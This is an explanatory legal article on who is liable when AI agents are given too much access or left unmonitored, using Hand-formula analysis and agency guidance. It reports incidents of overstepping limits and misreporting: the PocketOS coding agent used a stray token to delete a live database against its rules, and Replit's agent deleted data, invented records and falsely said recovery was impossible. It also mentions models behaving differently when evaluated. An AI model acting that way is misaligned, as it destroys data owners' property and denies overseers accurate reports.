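# Liability for giving AI agents too much access or failing to monitor dangerous tasks

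## AI agents, the access they are given and the parties who can be liable

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools such as databases, browsers or code. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and sort IT requests, and individuals use them as personal assistants. Because agents act inside real systems, a mistake can delete records, leak personal data or stop a machine. Liability law determines who pays for the damage. The outcome depends largely on how much access people gave the agent, what they asked it to do and how closely they watched it.

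Courts have barely begun to address these questions. In 2026 the Solicitors Journal, a British legal magazine, found no decision directly on point, so lawyers reason from general rules that long predate AI agents. In the United States those rules are mostly state law. England and Singapore apply common law, which judges develop case by case, and the European Union adds its own product and AI legislation to the national laws of its members.

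### How an agent acts, and what limits it

A chatbot produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, while an agent can also take actions itself. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a loop in which the software takes in an instruction, fetches more information based on it, processes the results, may take an action, and returns a response. The agent may repeat this loop many times during one task, fetching more data and tools for the model as the work goes on.

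The model in an agent only produces output, some of which names a tool and the inputs for it. The tool, usually conventional code, performs the action, such as querying a database or sending an email. In an agent that operates a computer screen, for example, the model receives a screenshot and returns a command to click at certain coordinates, and a separate program performs the click.

Most systems worth connecting to an agent restrict who can give them commands. The agent needs permission to read, change or delete something, and it usually exercises that permission through a credential (a password, key or token). Booth and colleagues describe OAuth, a standard for issuing tokens, as the primary method of authorising agents under the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking models to outside tools. The agent's software sends the token with its request, and the receiving system carries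 out the request if the token covers it. The receiving system normally checks only the credential, not whether the action is sensible or whether the person who set the task would have wanted it.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the example of an organisation that sets up an agent to install software patches and grants it broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

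The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes what an agent can do (its action-space) from how freely it chooses (its autonomy). Action-space depends on the agent's tools and the permissions it has for them, while autonomy depends on its instructions and how much humans are involved. A tightly restricted programming agent can list the files in a directory but needs approval to open one, and cannot write anything or access the web. One with far more access and autonomy can browse the web, write code, run tests and release the result on its own.

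The framework lists autonomy among the factors that make an error more likely, and the scope of the agent's actions among those that make it more severe. Permissions therefore limit the damage an agent can do. An agent that can only read a database may misread or leak it, but cannot wipe it, even if it badly misunderstands its instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that privileges "directly determine the level of risk". Permissions beyond what the task requires are called excessive privileges. The security rule against them, least privilege, allows a user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it.

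An agent's access extends as far as the credentials it can use, which may be well beyond what anyone meant to grant. PocketOS, a small software company, lost its live database and backups on 24 April 2026 through a single call to its cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The coding agent that made the call used a token it had found in an unrelated file, according to Ticong (2026), in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*.

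The system an agent acts on also has to enforce its own rules. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an assistant that a user had asked to book a gym class. The agent made changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had not explicitly approved either action.

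### The parties and what each controls

Even a small incident of this kind involves several companies. The fullest account of them is IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper that collects the views of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community. Its annex examines what each actor controls, what it does not control, and where it could have made an error. The paper's "system provider" is the vendor, its "deployer" is the connecting firm and its "end user" is, in most cases, the operator.

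| Party | What it controls | What it does not control | Possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer: trained the AI model inside the agent | Training data and method, safety tests, built-in safeguards, stated limits on use | How others adapt, instruct and use the model | Faulty training data, weak filters, poor security |
| Vendor: built the agent from a model and tools, and supplies it to others | Workflow design, standing instructions, choice of tools, features for human approval and observation | How customers use the agent, and the quality of their data | Design flaws, poor security |
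| Connecting firm: links the agent to its systems and sets its permissions | Access to data, rights to read, write or delete, extra safeguards, oversight procedures | Flaws in the vendor's design, outages in outside tools | Choosing an unsuitable use, failing to test or monitor, poor security |
| Operator: gives the agent a particular task | The goal, its context and limits, watching the work, approving steps at set points | Flaws in the vendor's design, outages in outside tools | Skipping a required review, using the agent outside its approved purposes |
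| Third party: suffers harm without having built, connected or instructed the agent | Very little, beyond challenging a decision or seeking a remedy | Every decision in the AI supply chain | Supplying wrong information that the agent then relies on |

The annex was a working document for the group's meetings, and IMDA presents it as neither exhaustive nor final. Staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta took part alongside academics, bankers and practising lawyers, though none spoke for their institutions. The annex is a good guide to what each party can do, but it does not establish that a court would hold any party liable.

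Control over an agent is partly a matter of degree. A model developer can cut off a customer if it offers the model as an online service, but not if it has released the model for download. A connecting firm has more say over an agent it commissioned than over one it bought off the shelf. The annex also lists actors between the model and the finished agent, including companies that supply tools and those that run the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates the steps of a long task. Any of these actors can be the source of excessive privileges. A tool's author can write its authorisation code too loosely, and the orchestration software can give the agent access to more data than anyone intended. The annex describes an "orchestration layer operator" as a service or internal team that configures and runs workflows. When it sets permissions, it is doing the connecting firm's job.

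The group disagreed about how much to expect of companies far from the final use. Some members thought a model developer should guard against general risks, such as false output or vulnerability to malicious prompts, because it cannot anticipate every use of its model. Others replied that the developer has the most control over the model's basic behaviour, so it should build in strong safeguards and tell everyone downstream about the remaining risks. Both sides accepted that the answer depends on the facts. Commentators in the United States also face the question of how to divide liability. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists four parties who might share it: the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task.

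### Connecting firm and operator

The connecting firm and the operator make the decisions closest to the accident, and they usually stand in one of three relations.

The company that gives an AI agent access is often the one that chooses its tasks. Dayos, a business software firm that appears as a case study in IMDA's governance framework, replaced its IT ticketing system with an agent built on its own platform. Dayos itself supplied the agent, gave it access and chose its task.

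In other cases the connecting firm is an employer and the operator is an employee. At PwC Singapore, another of the framework's case studies, an internal team builds and maintains agents that draft parts of reports, and staff tell the agents which sections they need. The employee giving an instruction may have had no say over the agents' permissions, and whoever set those permissions may never see the instruction.

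The remaining arrangement is between a supplier and a customer. The Singapore group worked through a hypothetical case in which Company Y provides a personal assistant to a consumer named Alice, under terms that leave her responsible for whatever the agent does. Alice then widens the agent's access by giving it a link to a document with her phone number and credit card details. The group briefly considered treating her as a deployer before settling on user. The labels depend on what each party did, so a customer who hands over credentials has taken on part of the connecting firm's role.

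### Why the claim must reach a person or company

In most legal systems, according to the Solicitors Journal, an AI agent cannot be sued because only a legal person (a human being, a company or another body that the law recognises) can owe duties, face a lawsuit or pay damages. The Singapore group took the same view, as did Lavy, Munden and colleagues in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The law firm Freshfields explains in its summary, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), that because an AI system has no legal personality, responsibility has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it. The statement does not bind any court, but it may still carry weight because, as Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, courts have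 widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets.

Judges have treated older software in the same way. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case from 2020, trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a failure in Quoine's systems. Quoine argued that the trades should be undone because the other side knew of the mistake. The majority considered what the programmer of the other side's software knew when writing it, found that the programmer had no knowledge of such a mistake, and held Quoine to the trades. That software followed fixed rules, but an AI agent may do things its programmer never contemplated, and IMDA's group regarded whether the same approach suits AI agents as an open question.

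In the law of agency, an agent is a legal person with authority to act for another, the principal. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it is not an agent in that sense. The Singapore group briefly discussed using agency rules to hold the company behind the software liable, then concentrated on contract and negligence.

Businesses in the supply chain will usually look first to their contracts. Ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so a third party with no contract has to rely on other law, most often negligence.

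### The elements of negligence

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care towards someone who was owed that care. IMDA describes its elements as broadly consistent across common law countries, though courts differ over the details. The person claiming compensation has to prove every element against each defendant.

The defendant must first have owed the claimant a duty of care. Singapore courts ask whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable, whether the parties' relationship was close enough, and whether policy reasons weigh against a duty. Closeness is the difficult requirement for AI agents. The working group noted that a vendor might be best placed to prevent an agent's harmful act and yet owe no duty to a stranger, because such a duty could be owed to anyone in the world. The counterargument is that vendors intend their products for use at scale, and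 customers already expect them to fix security flaws after sale.

The claimant then has to show breach, meaning that the defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of precaution that a court treats as reasonable in the circumstances. The working group's general view was that a party falls short when it puts too few safeguards in place within its own area of control. For a connecting firm, that area can include the choice of what to use the agent for.

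Causation is the link between the breach and the harm. English courts ordinarily test it by asking whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's act or omission. If the same damage would have followed even with proper care, the claim fails.

Finally, the damage must be recoverable, which means it must be of a type that was reasonably foreseeable and the claimant must prove its amount. If more than one defendant meets all these tests for the same loss, the court may have to divide responsibility among them, usually in percentages (called apportionment).

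Two other forms of liability do not depend on the defendant's own carelessness. Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable for harm without proof of carelessness. Vicarious liability makes a defendant liable for someone else's wrong because of their relationship, as when an employer is liable for an employee's wrong.

### An invented example: the water company

A water company buys an AI agent from a vendor. To connect it, the company gives the agent an administrator credential that covers both customer billing and the pump controls. A shift supervisor tells the agent to clear a backlog of alarms overnight, and nobody monitors it. The agent shuts down a pump, and the resulting flood causes $10 million of damage to a factory.

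## Granting access: when an agent's permissions are negligently broad

The water company took its biggest risk before the night of the flood, when someone gave the agent an administrator credential. This was probably the quickest way to get the agent working, because the credential opened every system it might need and nobody had to work out which permissions an alarm-clearing agent uses. The factory owner's lawyers will call that careless. To win on the point, they have to show that a reasonable water company would have granted less access, and that narrower access would have kept the pump running.

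### The choices behind a grant of access

A firm that connects an agent to its systems makes several choices, though it may make them all at once by pasting a single key into a settings page.

The organization deploying an agent chooses which systems it can access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give everyday examples of excessive access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The water company's credential covered customer billing, which is unrelated to pump alarms.

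Within each system, the firm chooses what the agent can do. Reading, writing and deleting are usually separate permissions. An agent that clears alarms has to read them and mark them as dealt with, but it does not need permission to switch off a pump.

The firm also decides whether the agent works on live systems or on a copy. Software companies commonly keep a test copy, called a staging environment, where they try out changes before customers see them. An agent confined to the copy can't damage the live systems. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a case reported in October 2026 in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished television season.

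If a credential never expires, any person or program that finds it can keep using it. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, with new ones issued on the spot for high-impact actions. In their hypothetical example, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then alter contracts and approve payments. In the records, this looks like a trusted agent's normal work, which delays discovery.

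Finally, the firm can decide how easy a mistake is to reverse. The agencies advise ranking an agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval before high-impact ones, such as a system reset or the deletion of critical records. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Backups also make mistakes easier to reverse, but they offer little protection if the agent's credential can delete them along with the originals.

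OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of software weaknesses, defines excessive agency as the weakness that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions. It traces the problem to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. The water company arguably had all three: a tool that could stop pumps, a credential that covered the whole plant, and no approval step at night.

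OWASP's definition applies whatever caused the model to malfunction, which helps a claimant because explaining why a model produced a particular command may be close to impossible. A claim about access only has to establish whether the pump controls, which are ordinary software, would have rejected the command if the credential had been narrower.

### How a choice becomes a breach

In an American negligence case, the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, and the jury normally decides whether the defendant breached it. Claimants usually name a specific precaution the company did not take, call an expert to testify that it was available, and argue that it would have prevented the harm. Each of the choices above has a narrower alternative that a claimant could name as that precaution.

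Singapore's working group reasoned in a similar way. The annex to IMDA's discussion paper lists "over-broad permissions" and a lack of approval thresholds as examples of unsafe configuration by whoever runs an agent's workflow. Some members pointed out that autonomy can be a design choice, as when a company gives an agent a web browser. On that view, a company that grants more freedom may have foreseen and accepted the risk of unintended behaviour. The group conceded that it is hard to say what level of safeguards is reasonable.

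The unnecessary permission must also have caused the harm. The agent did not need access to billing records, but that access did not cause the flood, so it could support a claim by a customer whose records leaked but not one by the factory owner. The factory owner would have to rely on the agent's permission to stop a pump, and that permission would have been necessary if the agent's job included running the pumps. The owner would then have to show that the company was careless in some other way, perhaps by giving an agent that job at all.

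A firm also does not breach its duty merely because a narrower permission existed, since almost any permission could be narrower. Courts need a way to decide when a firm has restricted access enough, and the best-known American attempt came from a case about a barge accident.

### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour, drifted into a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The tug company's men had handled the mooring lines badly. But the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours, and if he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save the barge. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal appeals court considered whether the barge owner should bear part of the loss because the attendant was away.

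Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the size L of the resulting loss, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and the owner bore part of the loss.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the cost of a precaution should be compared with the resulting reduction in expected loss. Suppose the water company could have bought and maintained a restricted credential for $40,000 a year, and that this would have cut the yearly chance of a $10 million loss from 2% to 0.2%.

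| | Administrator credential | Restricted credential |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a $10 million loss | 2% | 0.2% |
| Expected loss per year | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Yearly cost of the restriction | $0 | $40,000 |
| Expected loss plus cost | $200,000 | $60,000 |

The restriction saves $180,000 a year in expectation and costs $40,000. By Hand's test, the company was negligent not to adopt it.

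The same formula also limits the duty. Suppose a further restriction, giving every pump its own credential, would cost $30,000 a year and halve the remaining risk to 0.1%. The expected saving is only $10,000 a year, so the formula does not require the restriction. A company can therefore leave some risk in place, have an accident, and still have acted reasonably.

B, the burden of precaution, includes the price of the software and the work of finding out which permissions the agent uses, keeping that list current as its work changes, and dealing with jobs that fail because a permission is missing. An agent that stops at 3 a.m. to request access may leave the alarms uncleared until morning. These burdens are a defendant's best argument, since the narrowest credential available may also make the agent useless.

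*Carroll Towing* was a federal maritime case, and its formula does not bind every American court. Under California's standard jury instruction, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. English courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the cost of preventing it, usually without figures. The formula is best used to organise the argument.

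### Why the probability is so hard to find

The 2% is invented, and a real water company would struggle to find a better number.

The security firm Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. Estimating a probability from these cases would require knowing how many agents ran over the same period, what permissions they had, and how many accidents their owners kept quiet about. Identra's *What is excessive agency?* cites a 2025 survey in which 80% of companies said that their agents had taken unintended actions and 39% said that agents had accessed unauthorised systems, but an unintended action could be as minor as misfiling an email. Neither figure gives the yearly chance of a $10 million loss, and both Cyera and Identra sell products in this field.

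The company could test its own agent, but the results would be less reliable than they look. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent can act differently when given the same prompt, that small changes in wording can alter test results, and that some models behave differently during an evaluation. Earlier tests may also be irrelevant to a new version of the model.

Two years after *Carroll Towing*, Hand wrote in *Moisan v. Loftus* that the factors were seldom open to quantitative estimate. Juries work with rough magnitudes, which are often enough. If an engineer could have removed the pump permission in an hour, at a cost of $200, the change would have been worth making even if the chance of a $10 million flood were one in 40,000. The result is less certain with the $40,000 credential, because no expert on AI agents can currently tell an annual risk of 0.5% from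 one of 0.4%. If the original risk was 0.5%, cutting it by nine-tenths saves an expected $45,000 and the company should have paid. At 0.4%, it saves $36,000 and the company was entitled to refuse.

The formula is most convincing when a restriction is cheap, as many restrictions on access are. These restrictions also keep working when nobody is watching the agent, whereas monitoring has to be paid for every night.

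### Published guidance as evidence of reasonable care

A claimant who cannot prove the probability of harm (P) can still prove which precautions specialists recommended. American courts generally allow juries to consider safety codes and industry standards as evidence of reasonable care. These help show that the danger was known and that a precaution existed. They do not settle whether the defendant took reasonable care, although the breach of a statute sometimes can.

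*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the US NSA (2026) announced on 30 April, is likely to be cited in such cases. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the guidance lacks the force of law but may influence regulators' expectations and shape industry standards. Singapore's working group already uses it this way, referring readers to it for the technical measures when discussing what each party should have done.

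A claimant would quote the agencies' advice never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems". The water company gave its agent that kind of access. The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would rule out much of what businesses already do with agents, and a court would probably hesitate to go that far.

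Mayer Brown counts more than 100 recommendations in the document and tells clients to weigh them against business priorities and their own tolerance for risk. Some are demanding, such as requiring fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged action, and omitting one of these would be weak evidence of carelessness. Ignoring least privilege would be stronger evidence. It was standard security advice long before AI agents, and the agencies list it among the controls an organisation needs before adopting agents, so a company could hardly defend ignoring it by arguing that the technology was new.

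A water company has more specific advice available because its pump controls are operational technology, meaning computer systems that run physical equipment. The agencies refer readers to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with partners in December 2025. It advises operators to consider whether AI suits the equipment at all, and to keep human oversight and failsafe mechanisms around any AI they use. A water company could not argue, as a billing company could, that this guidance was never meant for it.

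Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the agencies behind the joint guidance, was blunter in a blog post reprinted by New Business. It wrote that humans remain accountable for the access an agent was granted, and that an organisation should decide who approves that access before connecting the agent to real systems. This is management advice that no court has to follow, but a company that cannot name the person who approved the administrator credential will make a poor impression on a jury.

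Guidance can also protect a defendant. A company that followed the agencies' advice on credentials and kept a record of doing so has good evidence that it took care.

### Why common practice is no full defence

The water company may argue that giving an agent administrator credentials isn't negligent if most utilities do the same.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand rejected the argument that following common practice is enough to avoid liability. Two tugs had lost their coal barges in a storm off the American east coast. Radio broadcasts had warned of the weather, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug owners did not supply them. The court still held the owners liable. Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He held that courts must ultimately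 decide what care requires.

The radio receivers in The T.J. Hooper were cheap and they worked. A restricted credential for an AI agent may be neither if the system it connects to offers only all-or-nothing keys. The jury can then treat common practice as evidence of B, the burden of taking the precaution, because firms that wanted to restrict their agents may have been unable to. Under The T.J. Hooper, custom is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defense. A firm that followed its industry in granting broad access therefore has little protection if a narrower key was available, and more if its suppliers sold none.

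### The PocketOS deletion

That difference between a key nobody chose and one nobody offered is central to the PocketOS accident, the best-documented of its kind. The company makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours after the data loss of 24 April 2026.

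PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It responded by using a token it had found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live database. Railway's system required no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

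PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. According to Crane, nobody there knew that it also worked for every other operation on Railway's interface, including deleting volumes, and Railway gave no warning when it issued the token. The volume-level backups were stored in the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

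Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Crane's announcement of 27 April, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway also changed its interface so that a volume deleted by command stays recoverable for 48 hours, a delay its web dashboard already had.

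### What each company could have restricted

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, but Railway more. He called the accident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure" and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. His own company had more control than his account suggests.

| Company | Role | What it could have restricted |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Connecting firm and operator | Where it kept the token, which files the agent could open, whether a second backup existed elsewhere |
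| Railway | Cloud provider | What one token could do, how quickly a deletion took effect, where backups sat |
| Cursor | Vendor of the agent | Whether the agent could send destructive commands without a person's approval |
| Anthropic | Model developer | The model's tendency to take destructive steps that nobody requested |

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway's command-line tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it had full access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered tokens for a whole account, a single project or a single environment, among other levels, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access. He also admitted that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave too much access.

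They may both be partly right. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes are limited by place, to a particular account, project or environment. Crane wanted tokens limited by type of action, so that a token for web domains could only change domains. A token confined to staging would probably have saved the live database. But PocketOS presumably needed to change domains on its live service too, and a token for the live environment might still have been able to delete the volume there. Railway did offer finer permissions through OAuth, but it designed that system for outside applications acting on a user's behalf.

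If PocketOS sued Railway, its best evidence might be the dashboard, which already gave a person who clicked "delete" 48 hours to change their mind. Once Railway had a reason to extend that delay to commands, it did so within days, which suggests that B was small. Railway also had an earlier warning from a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), in which a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident. A Railway employee replied that deletion by command was immediate and permanent, and that this was documented. A court could treat the documentation as fair warning to customers, or as proof that Railway knew about the hazard and left it in place.

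Railway would answer that PocketOS left a powerful, long-lived key in an ordinary file within reach of a coding agent. Crane replies that the company would never have stored the token there if it had known what the token could do. That is a fair point about the size of the loss, but a weaker one about whether PocketOS was careful, because even a token that could only change domains would have allowed an agent to take the company's website offline. PocketOS also kept no recent copy of its data outside Railway, although its customers could not run their businesses without that data.

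*Carroll Towing* is a closer precedent here than it first appears, because the barge owner was the injured party and the court used the formula to decide whether the owner's own carelessness should reduce what it recovered. PocketOS would face the same inquiry. The car rental firms would not, since they had no say over the token, but their contracts with PocketOS and the limits on suing a supplier for business losses could block their claims.

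Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that can stop commands that would alter or destroy live systems. He adds that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in a mode that was supposed to keep the agent from making changes. If that is accurate, Cursor knew that one of its restrictions had failed. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

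The joint guidance on agents came out six days after the deletion, so nobody could fault PocketOS for ignoring it, but OWASP's 2025 entry and the general rule of least privilege were already available. The next company to lose a database this way will have a harder time defending itself, because it will have had both the joint guidance and the PocketOS incident as warnings.

### Instructions are a weak substitute for permissions

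PocketOS had told the agent not to do this sort of thing. According to Crane, both Cursor's standing instructions and the company's own project rules were in force, and the agent afterwards wrote a list of the rules it had broken. Crane presents the list as a confession, but it is better evidence that the rules existed than of why the agent broke them.

In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, a commentary published by the advisory firm Seikouri, Brinsa (2026) treats the accident as a failure of permissions, observing that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. Brinsa connects this with remarks by Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on 25 September 2026 that he would resist treating AI tools as if they were people. Those remarks are not law, but they suggest how one regulator would receive the excuse that an agent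 "went rogue" when it used a key its owner had left accessible.

An accident on the coding platform Replit in July 2025 followed the same pattern. The investor Jason Lemkin was building an application there when Replit's agent deleted a live database. Galileo's *Production Guardrails for AI* recounts that Lemkin had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. The agent then invented 4,000 user records and reported that the deletion could not be reversed, but Lemkin reversed it himself. Replit's chief executive said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible".

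Explain Analyze's *If Your Guardrail Is a Prompt, You Don't Have a Guardrail*, a programmer's blog post about what appears to be the same accident, points out that an instruction makes some of a model's outputs less likely but cannot rule any out, and adds that a twelfth message in capitals would not have helped. A database account without permission to delete does rule out deletion, at least through that account.

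PocketOS's agent found a key that nobody had meant to give it, while Replit had given its agent access to the live database within its own product. Lemkin, a customer, had little control over that arrangement, so a claim about excessive access would mainly be against Replit. In the PocketOS case, the firm that connected the agent would have to answer for at least part of the excessive access.

Both cases weaken the defence that a company gave its agent clear instructions. Written rules still count as a precaution, and in 2024 a jury might have thought them sufficient. But agents ignored such rules in two well-publicised accidents, so a firm that relies on them alone now has reason to know they can fail.

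### The analogy with lending a car

The American doctrine of negligent entrustment seems to fit this situation well. Under it, someone who lends a car to a driver they know, or should know, is unfit can be liable when the driver injures another person. The claim is based on the lender's own carelessness in handing something dangerous to someone likely to misuse it.

Much of this doctrine applies to AI agents. The connecting firm hands over a credential that makes harm possible, and it may know that agents of this type sometimes run destructive commands. The doctrine also focuses on the moment of handing over, which is when the water company made its mistake. Knowledge is central too, so a firm that gives an agent access to the live database after it deleted test data last month resembles the owner who lends the car again after the first crash.

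The rule fits AI agents poorly in other ways too. California's standard jury instruction for lending a vehicle requires proof that the *driver* was negligent. An AI agent is not a legal person and so cannot be negligent, which means the claim fails at its first element. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, also describes the rule in terms of supplying a physical object to another person and limits it to physical harm. That limit might allow a claim for the flooded factory but probably not for a deleted database.

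The term "unfit" is also hard to apply to agents. A driver is unfit because of something the lender can often discover, such as drunkenness or a missing licence. An agent may complete the same task correctly 500 times and then delete a storage volume. The deletion is weak evidence of what the firm could have known when it issued the credential. If every agent counts as unfit because any agent might do this, the doctrine comes close to liability without fault.

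A claimant loses little by leaving the analogy out, because ordinary negligence already covers whether the firm acted reasonably in granting the access, and it does not require an unfit driver. The analogy is more useful when a human takes the driver's role. Suppose the water company gives its agent, which has access to the pump controls, to a new shift supervisor who has had no training and has already misused the agent once. The supervisor can be negligent, the company knew of the danger, and the agent takes the place of the car. A court would still have to decide whether access to software counts as supplying an object, but the claim would otherwise have all its elements, including the supervisor's own conduct in instructing the agent.

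## Assigning a dangerous task: what the operator must do

As the operator, the shift supervisor at the water company picked the task, worded it and left it to run overnight. The supervisor did not issue the administrator credential and may not have known how much access it gave. But a court could find the supervisor's choices careless even if the company had set the agent's permissions well.

### What makes a task dangerous

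In negligence law, the danger of a task depends, as with access, on how likely and how serious the harm is. The law has no list of dangerous tasks. In the English case of *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951), the House of Lords held that an employer should have given goggles to a mechanic with one good eye, because an accident that would blind a colleague in one eye could blind him completely.

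A task is most clearly dangerous when it is likely to harm outsiders. An agent that runs pumps can flood the neighbours, whereas one that summarises maintenance reports badly mostly wastes its owner's time. Irreversible steps, such as sending a payment, add to the danger because checking them afterwards is too late.

A task can also be dangerous because the easiest way to finish it is to break a rule. For example, when told to "clear the alarms", the agent can clear a pump's alarm by finding the fault, marking the alarm as seen or switching off the pump, and the supervisor's wording allowed all three. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns weeks later to find it running an illegal pyramid scheme.

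An agent is probably more likely to use forbidden means when the permitted ones won't work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw this in one of its own tests. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, says there is good reason to think near-impossible tasks push models towards "more transgressive" solutions.

Finally, the agent may not have been built for the conditions it will work in. If a vendor designed and tested an agent to sort IT requests, its good record at that task is little evidence that it can handle pump alarms.

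### The operator's duties, from choosing the task to stopping it

No court has yet listed the duties of people who instruct agents. The duties described here follow from ordinary negligence principles and from the IMDA working group's view of what a user controls.

The operator first has to choose a suitable task. The supervisor could have asked the agent for a sorted list of alarms by morning and left the equipment to the day shift. That would have dealt with much of the backlog at almost no risk, so the defence would find it hard to justify the riskier task under the Hand formula.

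The operator must then write down the agent's limits. An instruction such as "Mark duplicates as read, change no equipment, leave anything unclear for the day shift" takes a minute to write. The limits must also leave the agent a permitted way to finish, or they create the near-impossible task that AISI warns about.

The operator should then use the safeguards the vendor supplies, such as a read-only setting, a spending cap or a step that holds risky actions for approval. Using them is usually very little burden because the vendor has already built them. A vendor that supplied none weakens its own defence and strengthens the operator's.

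When the agent asks for approval, the operator has to make a real decision. Under IMDA's annex, accepting output unchecked is an error if the user was required to check it. But an operator who faces 200 requests a night, many of them unintelligible, can't review them properly. A court would have to consider who designed that arrangement before blaming the person who approved them.

Last, the operator must stop the agent when warned. The warning might be an alert, a complaint from a stranger or something odd in the agent's output. Experts can only guess at the probability of harm before a warning, but once warned, the operator knows that something is wrong, and letting the agent run any longer is hard to excuse. The duty to monitor covers how hard an operator must look for warnings.

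### Professionals and the "reasonable non-technical user"

English courts compare professionals with competent members of their own profession, a test that goes back to *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). An engineer who assigns an agent to pump controls must therefore act as a competent engineer would, which includes knowing not to silence a pump's alarm by switching off the pump.

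Courts have treated amateurs less consistently. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a householder fitted a door handle that came off when a visitor pulled it, and the visitor fell. The Court of Appeal required the skill of a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small household job, not that of a professional working for pay, and the householder won. But in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the same court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent, qualified driver.

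For general-purpose agents marketed to the public, some members of IMDA's group proposed judging consumers by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would be likely to do. Sorting users by sophistication seemed unwieldy, although the group noted that the law can vary the standard with the person, as it does between executive and non-executive directors. The proposal comes from a discussion paper and is not a rule of Singapore law.

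The proposal treats the consumer more like the householder than the learner driver, which seems right for now. Part of Lord Denning's reasoning in *Nettleship* was that a strict standard would not ruin the learner, because drivers must carry insurance. People who use AI assistants are not required to have similar insurance. The drawback of the lower standard is that a stranger whose data leaks may have to find someone else to sue if a novice gave the instruction, even though the loss is the same as if an expert had given it.

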